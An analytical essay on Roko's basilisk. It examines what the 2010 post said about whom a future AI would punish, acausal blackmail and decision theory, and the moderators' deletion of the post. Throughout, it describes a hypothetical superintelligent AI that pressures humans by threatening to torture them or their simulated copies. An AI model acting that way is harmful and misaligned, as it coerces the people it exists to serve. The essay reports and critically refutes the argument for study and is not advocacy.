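# The claim that Roko's basilisk threatens only those who have heard of it

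## What the 2010 post said about who would be punished

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who could have helped create it but did not. In the version most people hear, the AI punishes only those who have heard of the idea, so anyone who explains it to a friend puts the friend in danger.

"The knowledge premise" is the claim that the basilisk endangers only people who have heard of it. Roko, the pseudonymous user who posted the argument in July 2010, wrote something different.

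Roko posted on LessWrong, a discussion site founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many of the site's regulars worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They thought a machine far more intelligent than people might cause or prevent such a catastrophe, depending on the goal its designers gave it.

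Yudkowsky's candidate for that goal was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that the AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky has called the proposal obsolete as of 2004, the year he published it, but people were still discussing it as a live plan in 2010, according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, a long and mostly hostile account of the affair. So the AI in Roko's argument is the one SIAI hoped for, not a hostile or broken one. It has a humane reason to want to exist sooner, since more than 150,000 people die every day and it might have saved them.

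The argument also needs two ideas from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. One is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one may later have no reason to perform. A shop that prosecutes every shoplifter loses money on most of the cases but gains by deterring theft. The other idea is that two parties who never communicate may still adjust their behavior to each other if each can work out what the other would do. LessWrong's regulars called the friendly form of this acausal trade. Stuart Armstrong, another poster, had written about the unfriendly form, acausal blackmail, in March 2010. In acausal blackmail, nobody sends a threat, but the victim works out what the blackmailer would do, and the blackmailer works out how the victim would respond.

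### A post about generous people

On 22 July Roko published *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden*, a post about the private cost of giving money away. It borrows its reasoning from the economics of lobbying. Someone who gives most of their income to an efficient charity takes from a few people (friends, a partner, children) to help billions of strangers by a tiny amount each. The few notice and retaliate, while the strangers don't notice the help. Roko gave the example of somebody important in the existential-risk movement whose partner had pressed them to do less of the work for the sake of the relationship.

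The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The trick relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor firmly precommits to giving away all the winnings, then buys a lottery ticket. In some branch, a version of the donor wins and gives the money away. In nearly all the others, the donor loses only the price of the ticket and has no quarrel at home.

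The paragraph about punishment appears in the middle of this scheme. When read straight after the previous day's post, it seems to extend that post's complaint that friends and partners punish the altruist, adding that the beneficiary might do so too.

### Whom the AI would punish

Roko wrote of a "positive singularity", in which superhuman AI arrives and things go well, and of a "singleton", the single AI that ends up in charge. He raised the "ominous possibility" that this AI will have precommitted to punish "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and who gave less than 100 percent of their disposable income to the cause. This description requires only that donors knew about existential risks, so it includes people who had never heard of the punishment or of Roko.

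Every donor Roko knew of would fail a literal 100 percent standard, because he had written one day earlier that he knew of nobody who had given even 99.5 percent of their disposable income to any charity. He then seems to have softened the standard, writing that the future might be "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers" and suggesting the least generous half. That is inconsistent with the 100 percent rule, under which nearly everybody who knows would be in trouble, because a donor's safety would now depend on how much other donors give. Roko was evidently not trying to define precisely who would be punished, though later writers sometimes treat the condition as exact.

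People "currently ignoring the problem" would not be punished at all, and Roko expected a world of fun and plenty for them. But "ignoring" is a loose word. It covers a farmer who has never come across the idea of existential risk. It also seems to cover an accountant who came across the idea once and did nothing about it, although the accountant knew about existential risk in some sense and had money to give. Roko left it unclear whether the accountant would be punished.

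Roko then noted that a donor could take the possible punishment into account and give more to escape it. But "if you're thinking like that", he wrote, the AI is "even more likely to want to punish you". The popular version comes from this passage.

That remark compares probabilities. The donors it describes were already in danger because they knew about existential risk, and their reasoning made punishment more likely. By "thinking like that", Roko had in mind reasoning about the punishment and letting it affect how much one gives, so a reader who hears the argument, finds it silly and changes nothing doesn't raise the probability.

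The knowledge premise treats this aggravating circumstance as the whole offence. An SIAI supporter who gave a tenth of their income in 2010 but happened not to look at LessWrong on 23 July would be safe under the knowledge premise, although Roko's wording clearly puts them in the target group. A schoolboy who has watched a video about the basilisk, has no income and thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy would be punished under the knowledge premise. Roko's wording barely applies to him, since he is hardly a potential donor and doesn't believe in the risk he was supposed to know about.

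The popular version has some merit, because anyone who explains why the AI would punish people has to mention existential risk, and a newcomer could pick up the dangerous knowledge from that explanation. But an SIAI fundraising letter or any newspaper article about human extinction would have done the same harm. The worry also existed before the post, in which Roko mentioned a person at SIAI who had already had nightmares about the scenario.

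### What Roko wanted done about it

Roko was partly trying to point out a possible flaw in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as RationalWiki's article on the basilisk notes. But many retellings present the basilisk as a way to extract donations. The same article introduces it as a futurist relative of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible penalty for disbelief is so large. On this reading, fear of punishment is supposed to make people pay for the AI's development.

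Both readings assume that an AI built to the CEV plan would torture many of its own supporters. Somebody who regards the arrival of that AI as settled might conclude that it is wise to pay, while somebody who thinks the design is still open to choice will conclude that nobody should build it. Roko held the second view. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring SIAI a mob with pitchforks instead of more money, Roko agreed and sided with the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

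Roko didn't tell donors to give more out of fear, since by his own account that made things worse for them. He suggested the lottery ticket instead. A donor who had sincerely promised all the winnings would keep that promise in the branch where the ticket won, and Roko thought this would count. This is hard to reconcile with his own warning, because someone who buys a ticket to escape the punishment has taken the punishment into account and acted on it, and that way of thinking was supposed to attract the AI's attention. Perhaps he thought that full payment in one branch cancelled the problem. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, he answered only "sure", which makes it hard to judge how serious he was.

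The idea that reading about the basilisk is dangerous first appears in the thread under the post. RationalWiki's editors report that commenters complained that reading Roko's words had made them likelier targets. The editors don't name or quote any of these commenters, and they also describe the thread as containing "extensive refutation" of the argument. The surviving quotations fit the description of refutation better. Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposing AI. Another participant thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI. Roko replied, "Why so small?" and added that with 10<sup>50</sup> lives at stake, the gain from a slight reduction in existential risk could outweigh those odds.

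Yudkowsky, who deleted the whole discussion within hours, warned people against thinking about distant blackmailers in detail. But in the complaint that RationalWiki reports, the commenters thought that reading the post had *increased* their chance of punishment and that the AI would now punish them even more. On Roko's terms, they were already targets before they opened the post, because they were regulars on a site about existential risk. They did not claim that people who haven't heard of the argument are perfectly safe.

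### A name that fits the popular version better

The name, which Roko didn't choose, may have contributed to the belief that the basilisk threatens only those who have heard of it. A commenter on the original post, jimrandomh, compared the idea to the deadly image in David Langford's science-fiction short story "BLIT". In the following months, people on LessWrong mostly called it "the Forbidden Post". Another user, cousin_it, wrote "Roko's basilisk" in a comment on 13 February 2011, the earliest use that RationalWiki's editors found, and the phrase caught on more widely towards the end of 2012.

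The basilisk of European legend kills whoever sees it. Langford's story gives the monster a computational explanation. It appeared in the September/October 1988 issue of the magazine *Interzone*, according to his website, Ansible. He told the science-fiction magazine Lightspeed that he had been wondering about images that "the human optical software can't process". The SF Encyclopedia describes basilisks of this kind as data that halt or crash the mind, and cites a 1978 forerunner, Christopher Cherniak's story about a riddle that puts people into a coma. Langford's villains paint their images at night on hoardings, shop windows and Tube carriages. Langford explains in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* that they have to wear distorting goggles while they work.

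The goggles matter because the harm in "BLIT" reaches a person only through the eyes, so someone who doesn't look is safe, however close they stand. Under the knowledge premise, someone who hasn't heard of the basilisk is safe in the same way. The AI in Roko's paragraph instead looks back over people's lives and decides whom to punish by what they knew about existential risk and what they gave, so a donor gains no protection by not hearing about the basilisk.

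People took the word "basilisk" from the story and used it for information that harms whoever takes it in. This is one kind of information hazard, a broader term for risks that arise from spreading true or possibly true information. A recipe for a nerve agent is also an information hazard, but it mostly endangers people who haven't read it. People who called Roko's argument a basilisk were therefore classing it as something that harms only its audience.

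### How later versions word the target

After Yudkowsky deleted the post, most outsiders learned of it secondhand. RationalWiki's editors say theirs was about the only site discussing it. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, also cites the original post from RationalWiki's copy. Press coverage came later. IFLScience, a popular science site, quotes Roko's sentence about donors but then describes a wider group of targets. In an article about Elon Musk and the singer Grimes, whose romance began with a basilisk joke, The Conversation added that everybody may already be living inside the AI's simulation. Tom Chivers retold the argument in his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, and West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reprints the passage. A character in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* also gave a version in 2018.

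| Version | Whom the AI punishes | What they must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Roko, July 2010 | Potential donors who gave less than everything | That existential risks exist |
| RationalWiki, opening lines | Those who did not help, "including those who merely knew" such an AI was possible | Nothing, for those who did not help |
| RationalWiki, later in the article | Those who "did not help sufficiently" | The importance of the task |
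| IFLScience | Anyone who knew and failed to act | That the AI might come |
| Chivers, in West Coast Stat Views | "You", for "not working hard enough" | Not stated |
| The Conversation | "We", if the world is already a simulation | Not stated |
| *Silicon Valley* | "Those of us who did not help" | Not stated |

In other summaries, the AI punishes anyone who imagined it, or anyone who knew it might one day exist. Some summaries drop the knowledge condition, and others change what the person has to know. Most replace Roko's condition about money with a vague duty to help.

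The knowledge premise appears in a single step of RationalWiki's summary. The site's editors write that the punishment technically applies only to people who knew the importance of the task in advance and didn't do enough. They add that, "in this respect", merely knowing about the basilisk, for instance by reading their article, exposes a person to it. This doesn't follow, because someone who reads the article learns that a few people on the internet in 2010 thought the task supremely important, and may well conclude that they were wrong.

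The editors suggest that a religious doctrine might explain why the step feels natural. Many Christian and Islamic theologians have held that people who die without hearing of the true religion may be saved, while those who heard it and rejected it go to hell. Readers who know that doctrine can easily fit the basilisk into it. But in the doctrine, people go to hell for rejecting the message, whereas Roko's remark about "thinking like that" concerned donors who had accepted it and were trying to comply.

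## Whether knowing about the AI gives it a reason to punish you

The knowledge premise starts from the fact that a threat can change the behavior only of people who know about it. An AI could not use threats to get help from someone who had never heard of it. The economist Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that the other side has to know about both the threat and the commitment behind it. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't contact. Schelling proposed, as a "perhaps impractical suggestion", a law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives to make kidnapping unprofitable.

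Ignorance is therefore good protection, but Schelling argued that real obstinacy and simple disbelief also make a threat useless. In *The Art of Commitment*, he described how British and American diplomats in the early 1950s dealt with Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, during his dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. They tried to explain what would happen to his country if he didn't give way, but apparently couldn't tell whether he understood, which Schelling compared to threatening a puppy. The threat failed even though Mossadegh had heard it.

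### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Suppose the AI arrives in 2060 and considers torturing a man who spent his money on a kitchen in 2010 instead of giving it away. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent should choose acts by their effects. Torturing the man can't change what he did in 2010, so it would only use up resources.

Ordinary threats have the same weakness. Schelling pointed out that once a threat has failed, the person who made it has no incentive to carry it out. People get round this by committing themselves in advance, for instance by staking their reputation on following through. The AI can't do that in time, because it doesn't exist until after people have decided. It might punish the man as a lesson to others, but Roko's AI is already in charge of the world and has few people left to deter. Human designers could make the commitment for it by announcing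 that they are building a machine that will punish everyone who doesn't help. That would be an ordinary threat made by people, which can be understood without an unusual decision theory.

Under logical decision theories, knowing about the AI might still give it a reason to punish you. Explanations of these theories usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a causal reasoner defects.

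If the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Under causal decision theory, you should still defect, because your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was an attempt to get the $10 by having an agent take into account the logical connection between its own choice and the choice of anyone who reasons the same way. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and the later functional decision theory (FDT) of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are closely related.

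The same reasoning can apply across time. Suppose Alice is alive now, and Bob is a program that someone will run after she has made her choice. She has a copy of his source code and is certain that he will exist. The code makes Bob reward her if she left him a large sum of money and punish her if she didn't. This gives her a reason to pay, although Bob has never sent her a message. If Bob were a causal reasoner, Alice would see from the code that he wouldn't punish her. But if he uses a logical decision theory, he can treat Alice's accurate model of him as another run of his own reasoning, so his decision about whether to punish also determines what she finds when she reads the code.

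Roko's argument has some force in this setting, but Alice has done far more than hear of Bob. She knows which program will run and exactly what it will do. Someone who has watched a short video about the basilisk knows only that somebody once described such a program.

An AI that began as a causal reasoner also wouldn't turn itself into Bob. It could see an advantage in becoming an agent that keeps its threats, but only threats against people who make their predictions about it after the change, because changing itself in 2060 can't cause anyone to have given more in 2010. An AI that punishes people for the past must have used a logical theory from the start or adopted one for some other reason.

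### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI loses C = 1 by punishing one person and gains G = 10 from each extra helper. Let *a* be the share of people in a group who help because of the threat. The AI gains *a*G per person in the group from those who help and loses (1 − *a*)C per person by punishing the rest, so the policy benefits the AI only if *a*G > (1 − *a*)C. With these figures, *a* must exceed 1/11, or about 9 percent. For a group of 1,000 people, the results are as follows.

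| Share who help because of the threat | Gain from helpers | Cost of punishing the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | +1,200 |
| 5% | 500 | 950 | −450 |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Even in the top row, a causal reasoner wouldn't punish anyone. By the time the AI exists, the 200 people have already helped, and punishing the other 800 would only take 800 off the total. A policy of punishment is attractive only to an AI that also counts its effect on people who predict it.

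The bottom row describes both people who have never heard of the threat and philosophers who know the argument well but would never act on it. The AI's motive to punish depends on how responsive people are to the threat, and knowing about the threat is necessary for responding to it but not sufficient. Roko's targets included donors who had never thought of a punishment. They couldn't respond to the threat, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing them.

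The risk also depends on how well the AI can tell people apart. If it could predict each person perfectly, it would punish nobody, since everyone who would yield to the threat would have helped and the others wouldn't be worth threatening. A cruder predictor might have to apply one policy to a whole group, such as everyone who has read about the basilisk. Someone in that group who would never yield could then be punished because others would. Knowledge could therefore endanger a person whose behavior it doesn't change, provided that more than 1 in 11 of the group would yield.

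### Refusing to pay

The usual reply to Roko is that people should refuse all blackmail, which reduces *a* to zero. Yudkowsky gave this reply in his first comment on the post, describing an "obvious equilibrium" of accepting every beneficial acausal trade and ignoring every attempt at acausal blackmail. In a later remark that *Roko's basilisk* reprints, he added that under decision theories like his, rational agents should ignore blackmail threats. So the theories under which Bob can threaten Alice also give her a reason to refuse.

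The size of the threat isn't supposed to change this. A page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, classes the basilisk as a "utility function inverter", roughly an agent that pressures its victim by threatening whatever the victim least wants. Someone who gives in to sufficiently horrible threats creates a reason for every such agent to make them.

However, nobody has fully formalized a decision theory that is immune to blackmail. Yudkowsky said in the same first comment that a proof would have to wait for a better version of his theory, and his 120-page paper on timeless decision theory leaves the formal algorithm for later. Rob Bensinger's 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* treats formalizing precommitment as part of an open problem in philosophy and computer science.

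Some philosophers think that refusing is wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT, this person should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. He also objects that FDT requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out probabilities under an impossible supposition.

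This gives Roko's argument only limited support. If Schwarz is right about rational choice, a rational AI reasons causally and has no motive to punish people for the past. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people have a reason to refuse. The danger comes from a mismatch, where the AI carries out its acausal threats but people give in to them. People can also refuse without following FDT. Schwarz notes that a causal reasoner proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will seldom attract blackmailers.

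A poster on LessWrong has argued that humans may be the weak side of such a mismatch, because many people stay frightened after reading the refutations and some may have learned too late that they should have committed to refusing. The poster also doubts that any norm against extortion among superintelligences would protect humans, who exclude animals from their own bargains in much the same way. I think the first argument confuses fear with compliance. Someone who fears the basilisk but gives nothing contributes nothing to *a*. RationalWiki's editors make the related point that decision theories don't bind humans, who can drop a theory when it gives terrible results.

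The worry about committing too late is more serious. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Stuart Armstrong's 2010 account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at an SIAI workshop, a stranger blackmails the Countess of Rectitude over her affair with Baron Chastity. He needs only to commit credibly to revealing the affair unless she pays. She generally pays, so he doesn't have to reveal anything. The Countess would have been safe if she had first committed to never paying and he had known it.

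Daniel Kokotajlo discusses this kind of contest in *The Commitment Races problem*. He argues that an agent that chooses by consequences is "cravenly submissive" to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. Agents therefore have an incentive to commit themselves early, before they have thought much about what they are committing to. A more optimistic post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposes that a civilization commit to refusing threats before it simulates any superintelligence, because a superintelligence would carry out threats only against those that had not committed. The post acknowledges that this proposal is still incomplete.

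Commitment races are the best support I can find in decision theory for the knowledge premise, because an agent in such a race can lose by learning something. But the harm comes from learning about another agent's actual commitment before settling one's own policy. Readers of Roko's post learned only that an AI might one day make such a commitment.

### Bluffing, and what a victim would have to know

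Even when the threat gets some people to help, the AI does better by not punishing the rest. In a 2014 statement on Reddit, Yudkowsky pointed out that a blackmailing AI would much prefer to have people believe its threat without having to carry it out. In the top row of the table, 200 people help because they expect punishment. If the AI then punishes nobody, it ends up with 2,000 instead of 1,200.

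Carrying out the threat makes sense only if enough people can tell a real threat from a bluff and would help only if it were real. By bluffing, the AI avoids the 800 it would lose by punishing, but it loses the help, worth 10 per person, of everyone who recognizes the bluff. Punishing is the better policy only if more than 80 of the 200 helpers would recognize a bluff and refuse to help.

Yudkowsky wrote in the same statement that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge needed to become a victim, even by deliberately trying. In a blog comment that July, quoted on RationalWiki, he compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, the book of forbidden lore in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He said someone would still need fairly detailed knowledge of the monster Cthulhu before it tried to eat their soul. He also said there were further obstacles but wouldn't describe them,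 so nobody else can assess them.

One answer to Yudkowsky is that a victim wouldn't need to understand a superintelligence's whole mind, because most of it doesn't affect whether the AI punishes people, and the argument for punishing them is short enough for a human to follow. Researchers on acausal trade have similarly suggested that agents could rely on short proofs about each other instead of full simulations.

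I don't think knowing the argument for punishment is enough to give the AI a reason to punish you. Someone who follows the argument learns that an AI could reason that way, but not whether a particular AI would act on it. That depends on everything else in the AI's mind, since it could consider the argument and then reject it. Schelling made a similar point about human threats, which are credible only to the extent that the victim can see that the threatener can't back out. To check this for an AI, a person would need something like Alice's copy of the source code.

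### Rival AIs and simulated copies

People who wanted to obey would also have to know which AI to obey. Yudkowsky's point in the original thread about an opposing AI is a version of the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which says there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko said in 2020 that his argument fails in the same way.

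The objection goes slightly too far if it assumes that opposite demands exactly cancel. Future AIs won't be a random draw from all possible minds, and hardly anybody is trying to build one that punishes people for helping to build it. But conflicting demands can weaken the threat without cancelling exactly. A donor who gives everything to one AI project may violate the demands of the AI that a competing project builds. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to attach it to visible acts with carefully defined limits, whereas Roko never settled how much a donor had to give.

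If the man with the kitchen dies in 2040, the AI can punish only a simulated copy of him, which it would have to reconstruct from whatever records survive. RationalWiki's editors argue that a person who doesn't regard the copy as himself has nothing to fear, so the AI has no reason to torture it. This is a good reply for people who die before the AI arrives, though some of them might pay to spare a copy even if they thought of it as a stranger. It doesn't help anyone who is still alive when the AI arrives.

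*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a post on LessWrong, uses copies differently, by comparing two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 ever wonders whether to obey something like the basilisk. In the second, the universe is full of simulated people who are all wondering about it. Anyone who wonders about it therefore has evidence that favors the second hypothesis by 10,000 to 1.

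This only multiplies the probability one started with, so somebody who began at one in a billion should end up at about one in 100,000. The post's author also came to suspect that the reasoning was flawed, since each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is you. In any case, the argument doesn't support the knowledge premise, because here thinking about the basilisk is a symptom of being in a simulation. A person who avoided the topic would miss the evidence and be no safer.

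### Would the AI spare people who hadn't heard?

The knowledge premise assumes that the AI would leave the ignorant alone. On the figures above it should, since it would lose 1 for each of them it punished and gain nothing. But the exemption gives everyone who has heard of the AI a reason to hide the idea from people they care about. If 20 percent of informed people respond, the AI loses an average of 1.2 for each person who would otherwise have been informed.

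If the AI also punished people who had never heard of it, silence would protect nobody, and anyone who wanted to save their friends would have to warn them. Similarly, courts refuse to accept ignorance of the law as an excuse partly because people would otherwise avoid learning the law. But punishing the ignorant would use resources. If a million people were ignorant, and 20 percent of those who heard of the threat responded, the AI would do better by punishing the ignorant than by sparing them only if the change of policy led about 455,000 of them to hear of the threat.

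Schelling thought that destroying the channels of communication may deter a threat, even when the motive is obvious. Someone who hears that a dangerous idea exists and refuses to read about it might therefore be as poor a target for the AI as someone who never heard of it.

Roko's AI would depend less on people spreading the idea, because some of its targets could work out the threat themselves, as the person at SIAI who had nightmares seems to have done.

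## Why the post was deleted and whether silence made sense

Yudkowsky replied to Roko within hours. In an angry comment, partly in capitals, he called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think about distant superintelligences in enough detail to give those superintelligences a motive to blackmail them. He gave that risk as one reason for banning the post, and the other was that it might give people "horrible nightmares". He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such superintelligences knew sufficient detail, and he wasn't sure that he did either.

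The post and all its comments were gone within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*. Yudkowsky wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this justified removing it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped it was. He also banned all further discussion of the topic. Roko deleted everything else he had written on the site and left.

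The ban lasted more than five years. Moderators periodically swept the site, leaving pages full of the words "comment deleted", and users who wanted to argue about the policy had to do so without describing what it covered. One user tried to end the ban by blackmail, threatening to raise existential risk by 0.0001 percent each time moderators censored a post. The user planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky followed his own advice about blackmail and didn't give in. In December 2010, after another deletion, the user said they had carried out the threat.

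Yudkowsky discussed the basilisk in an uncensored Reddit thread two and a half years after the post. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and put up a wiki page about the argument. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, published that month, Bensinger told users they could discuss it again, although moderators might still delete poor discussions.

### Nightmares and motives

Both reasons in Yudkowsky's comment concern people who read the post, so they are easy to confuse. But deleting the post could prevent nightmares whether or not the basilisk is a real threat, just as deleting a ghost story would prevent some nightmares whether or not ghosts exist.

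The second reason for deleting the post, to protect people from a future AI, makes sense only if people who don't know the idea are safer from that AI. As Roko worded it, LessWrong's regulars were already targets, so the deletion came too late to protect them.

For Yudkowsky, the threat required thinking in sufficient detail, a much stricter condition than having heard of the basilisk. So his second reason supports deletion only if some reader might have worked out the remaining detail from Roko's post.

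A user who had read the post before it was deleted described a similar pair of dangers. One was unlikely but extremely bad. The other was less serious, but the post contained evidence that it had already happened. The user was presumably referring to the nightmares of the person at SIAI.

Distress alone probably doesn't explain the ban. Another commenter pointed out that LessWrong had many arguments against religion, some vivid enough to throw a believer into a crisis, and that nobody was banning those. One user noticed that the site's later written deletion policy expressly excluded mental-health reasons from its clause on information hazards. This suggests that the second reason mattered more to the moderators than the notice implied, or at least that they never turned the first into a general rule.

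### The account Yudkowsky gave in 2014

In a longer explanation on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said that he had been foolish to yell at Roko and that he had acted in shock. Roko thought he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people who had the thought, and he had promptly posted it on the public internet.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed Roko was right, and that it was obvious to him that no AI built to the CEV plan would torture anyone for this. But he had immediately generalized from Roko's scenario to a family of similar ones, and he feared that some unknown variant might work. He thought the plausibility of Roko's version didn't matter, because learning about any of these scenarios benefited no one. He compared posting it to painting the deadly image on walls in "BLIT".

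A critic on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky's explanations "have varied". In one, the critic said, he was protecting people who suffered when they thought about the idea, while in the 2010 comment he was worried that it would make blackmail easier for superintelligences. The critic was right that these are very different motives, but both were in the 2010 comment, so Yudkowsky didn't invent one later to replace the other.

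The 2010 comment also supports part of the 2014 account. In the comment, Yudkowsky wrote about superintelligences and distant blackmailers in general, and said little about the humane AI in Roko's scenario. He also said he doubted anyone had the necessary knowledge. This is roughly what someone worried about variants would write.

Other parts of the comment fit Yudkowsky's later account less well. He told Roko that it takes real cleverness to have a "genuinely dangerous thought", and he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do extremely evil things. Most people would have taken this to mean that Roko's idea was dangerous as it stood. Yudkowsky admitted in 2014 that he should have added lengthy disclaimers. The nightmares, which came first in his 2010 explanation, play almost no part in the later account.

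The two accounts are compatible, but the later one makes the decision sound more principled than it probably was. Someone calmly following a procedure for dangerous ideas wouldn't have publicly explained, in capital letters, which kind of thinking gives a superintelligence its motive.

One LessWrong user guessed that Yudkowsky also deleted the post to protect SIAI's reputation. If even two to four frightened people had sold their possessions and given SIAI the money, the user reasoned, outsiders would have called it a cult, with some justification. The user stressed that this was speculation, and nothing Yudkowsky wrote about the deletion confirms it.

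### No upside, some risk

The argument for keeping quiet has four steps.

1. People gain nothing by learning the idea.
2. There is some chance that the idea, or a repaired version of it, harms people who think about it.
3. Nobody should expose others to a possible harm that brings them no benefit.
4. Therefore, nobody should publish the idea.

The argument for deletion depends mostly on its first step, the assumption that publishing has no benefit. Suppose publishing has a benefit B and a probability *p* of causing harm H. Publishing is then worthwhile only if B is greater than *p*H. If B is zero, any probability above zero is enough to rule it out, which is why Yudkowsky could say that the truth of the basilisk was irrelevant. But if B is 1 and H is a million, publishing is worthwhile whenever *p* is below one in a million, so the decision requires an estimate of *p*.

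B was probably not zero, because people who might build an AI have an interest in hearing about a possible flaw in the CEV plan. A critic argued that the ban slightly increased the chance of somebody overlooking this flaw when it mattered. Yudkowsky suggested in his angry comment that a friendly AI could cancel out whatever a blackmailer gained. This small design idea came out of the discussion he was about to delete. He could reasonably reply that designers should discuss such things in private, but that would mean the idea was useless only to the general reader.

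The second step covers two different harms, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom has a category for each. A nightmare is what *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls a psychological reaction hazard, where information makes people unhappy. The term "information hazard" was already in the paper's 2009 draft, before Roko's post.

Punishment by an AI looks more like what Nick Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard", where having some information makes a person a target. His main example is the death of Stalin's second wife in 1932. Officials attributed it to appendicitis, although she had apparently killed herself, and the people who knew the real cause were in grave danger. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate and were later sentenced to death in an allegedly unrelated trial.

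The resemblance is only partial. Stalin's government killed witnesses to protect a secret, whereas Roko's AI has no secret and would be interested in people who know about it only because they might respond to a threat. Bostrom treats blackmail separately and, like Schelling, notes that it requires the target to be aware of the threat. This is close to the knowledge premise, but Bostrom's blackmailer already exists and has the embarrassing information, while someone who reads Roko's post learns of a threat that perhaps nobody will ever make.

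A bad argument can be an information hazard even though Bostrom limits his definition to true information, because a true report of what the argument says can do harm. He gives the example of a man who believes every word of a scripture and doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. Truthfully telling him what the book says could kill him. Similarly, a LessWrong regular in 2010 who accepted timeless decision theory and regarded a simulated copy as himself might have been harmed by learning what somebody had derived from those beliefs. The harm would come from beliefs he already held, and it would be fear, or perhaps a ruinous donation, rather than punishment by an AI.

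Yudkowsky's view of the obstacles implies that *p*, the probability of the AI's punishment, is tiny. The "many gods" objection also applies to silence, since an AI that wanted people to know about it might punish the moderators for deleting the post.

The third step is hard to dispute as a rule for individuals. If Roko believed that his idea endangered everyone who read it, he shouldn't have posted it, and Yudkowsky's complaint that Roko had broken a moral rule "by his own lights" is fair. Roko seems to have partly agreed, since a user who had read the thread recalled Roko coming to accept that spreading the idea posed a real danger.

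But the conclusion concerns whether to publish, and Roko had already published by the time Yudkowsky acted. A moderator in that position can either let people discuss the topic or ban it, and people will know about the ban. One defender of the ban argued that if the post was false, it didn't deserve protection, and if it was true, no informed person would want to read it. Another user answered that the ban also covered true statements about why the post was false.

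### What the ban added

Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because people are drawn to secrets and infer that a hidden idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Internet users call this kind of backfire the Streisand effect.

The basilisk followed the same course. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor added a passage about an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it. After worried LessWrong readers emailed them for help, RationalWiki's editors wrote a full article about it. A journalist reported in 2012 that people in the LessWrong circle still avoided saying the idea aloud. By the end of 2014, *Slate* had published an article about it and the webcomic *xkcd* had joked about it. Almost nobody outside LessWrong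 would otherwise have read Roko's dense post.

The ban also made the argument look stronger than it was. The RationalWiki editor took it as proof that LessWrong's users believed the idea. Bensinger thinks the deletion and the ban are the main reason outsiders described those users as "freaked out", although commenters had promptly rejected Roko's basic points.

Some LessWrong users drew a similar inference. A secret argument is hard to check, so people have to judge it by how those keeping it secret behave. One user was willing to take Yudkowsky's word that the post was dangerous because he knew far more about AI. When another user doubted the danger, Yudkowsky asked whether the doubter's theory required him and several other long-standing members to be "really stupid about something that you can just see as obvious". The doubter answered that the ban made the study of friendly AI look like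 a joke.

For anyone already frightened, the worst effect of the deletion was the loss of the replies. Yudkowsky deleted the refutations in the original thread together with the post, and the later sweeps mostly removed counterarguments, according to *Roko's basilisk*. He did this deliberately. In 2014 he wrote that experts on information hazards shouldn't even explain why a dangerous proposal fails, in case somebody uses the explanation to repair it. That makes sense for a faulty nerve-agent recipe, because believing that the recipe works harms nobody, but a faulty argument for eternal torture harms people because they believe it. Bostrom suggests that when the danger lies in partial information, the best response may be to provide more.

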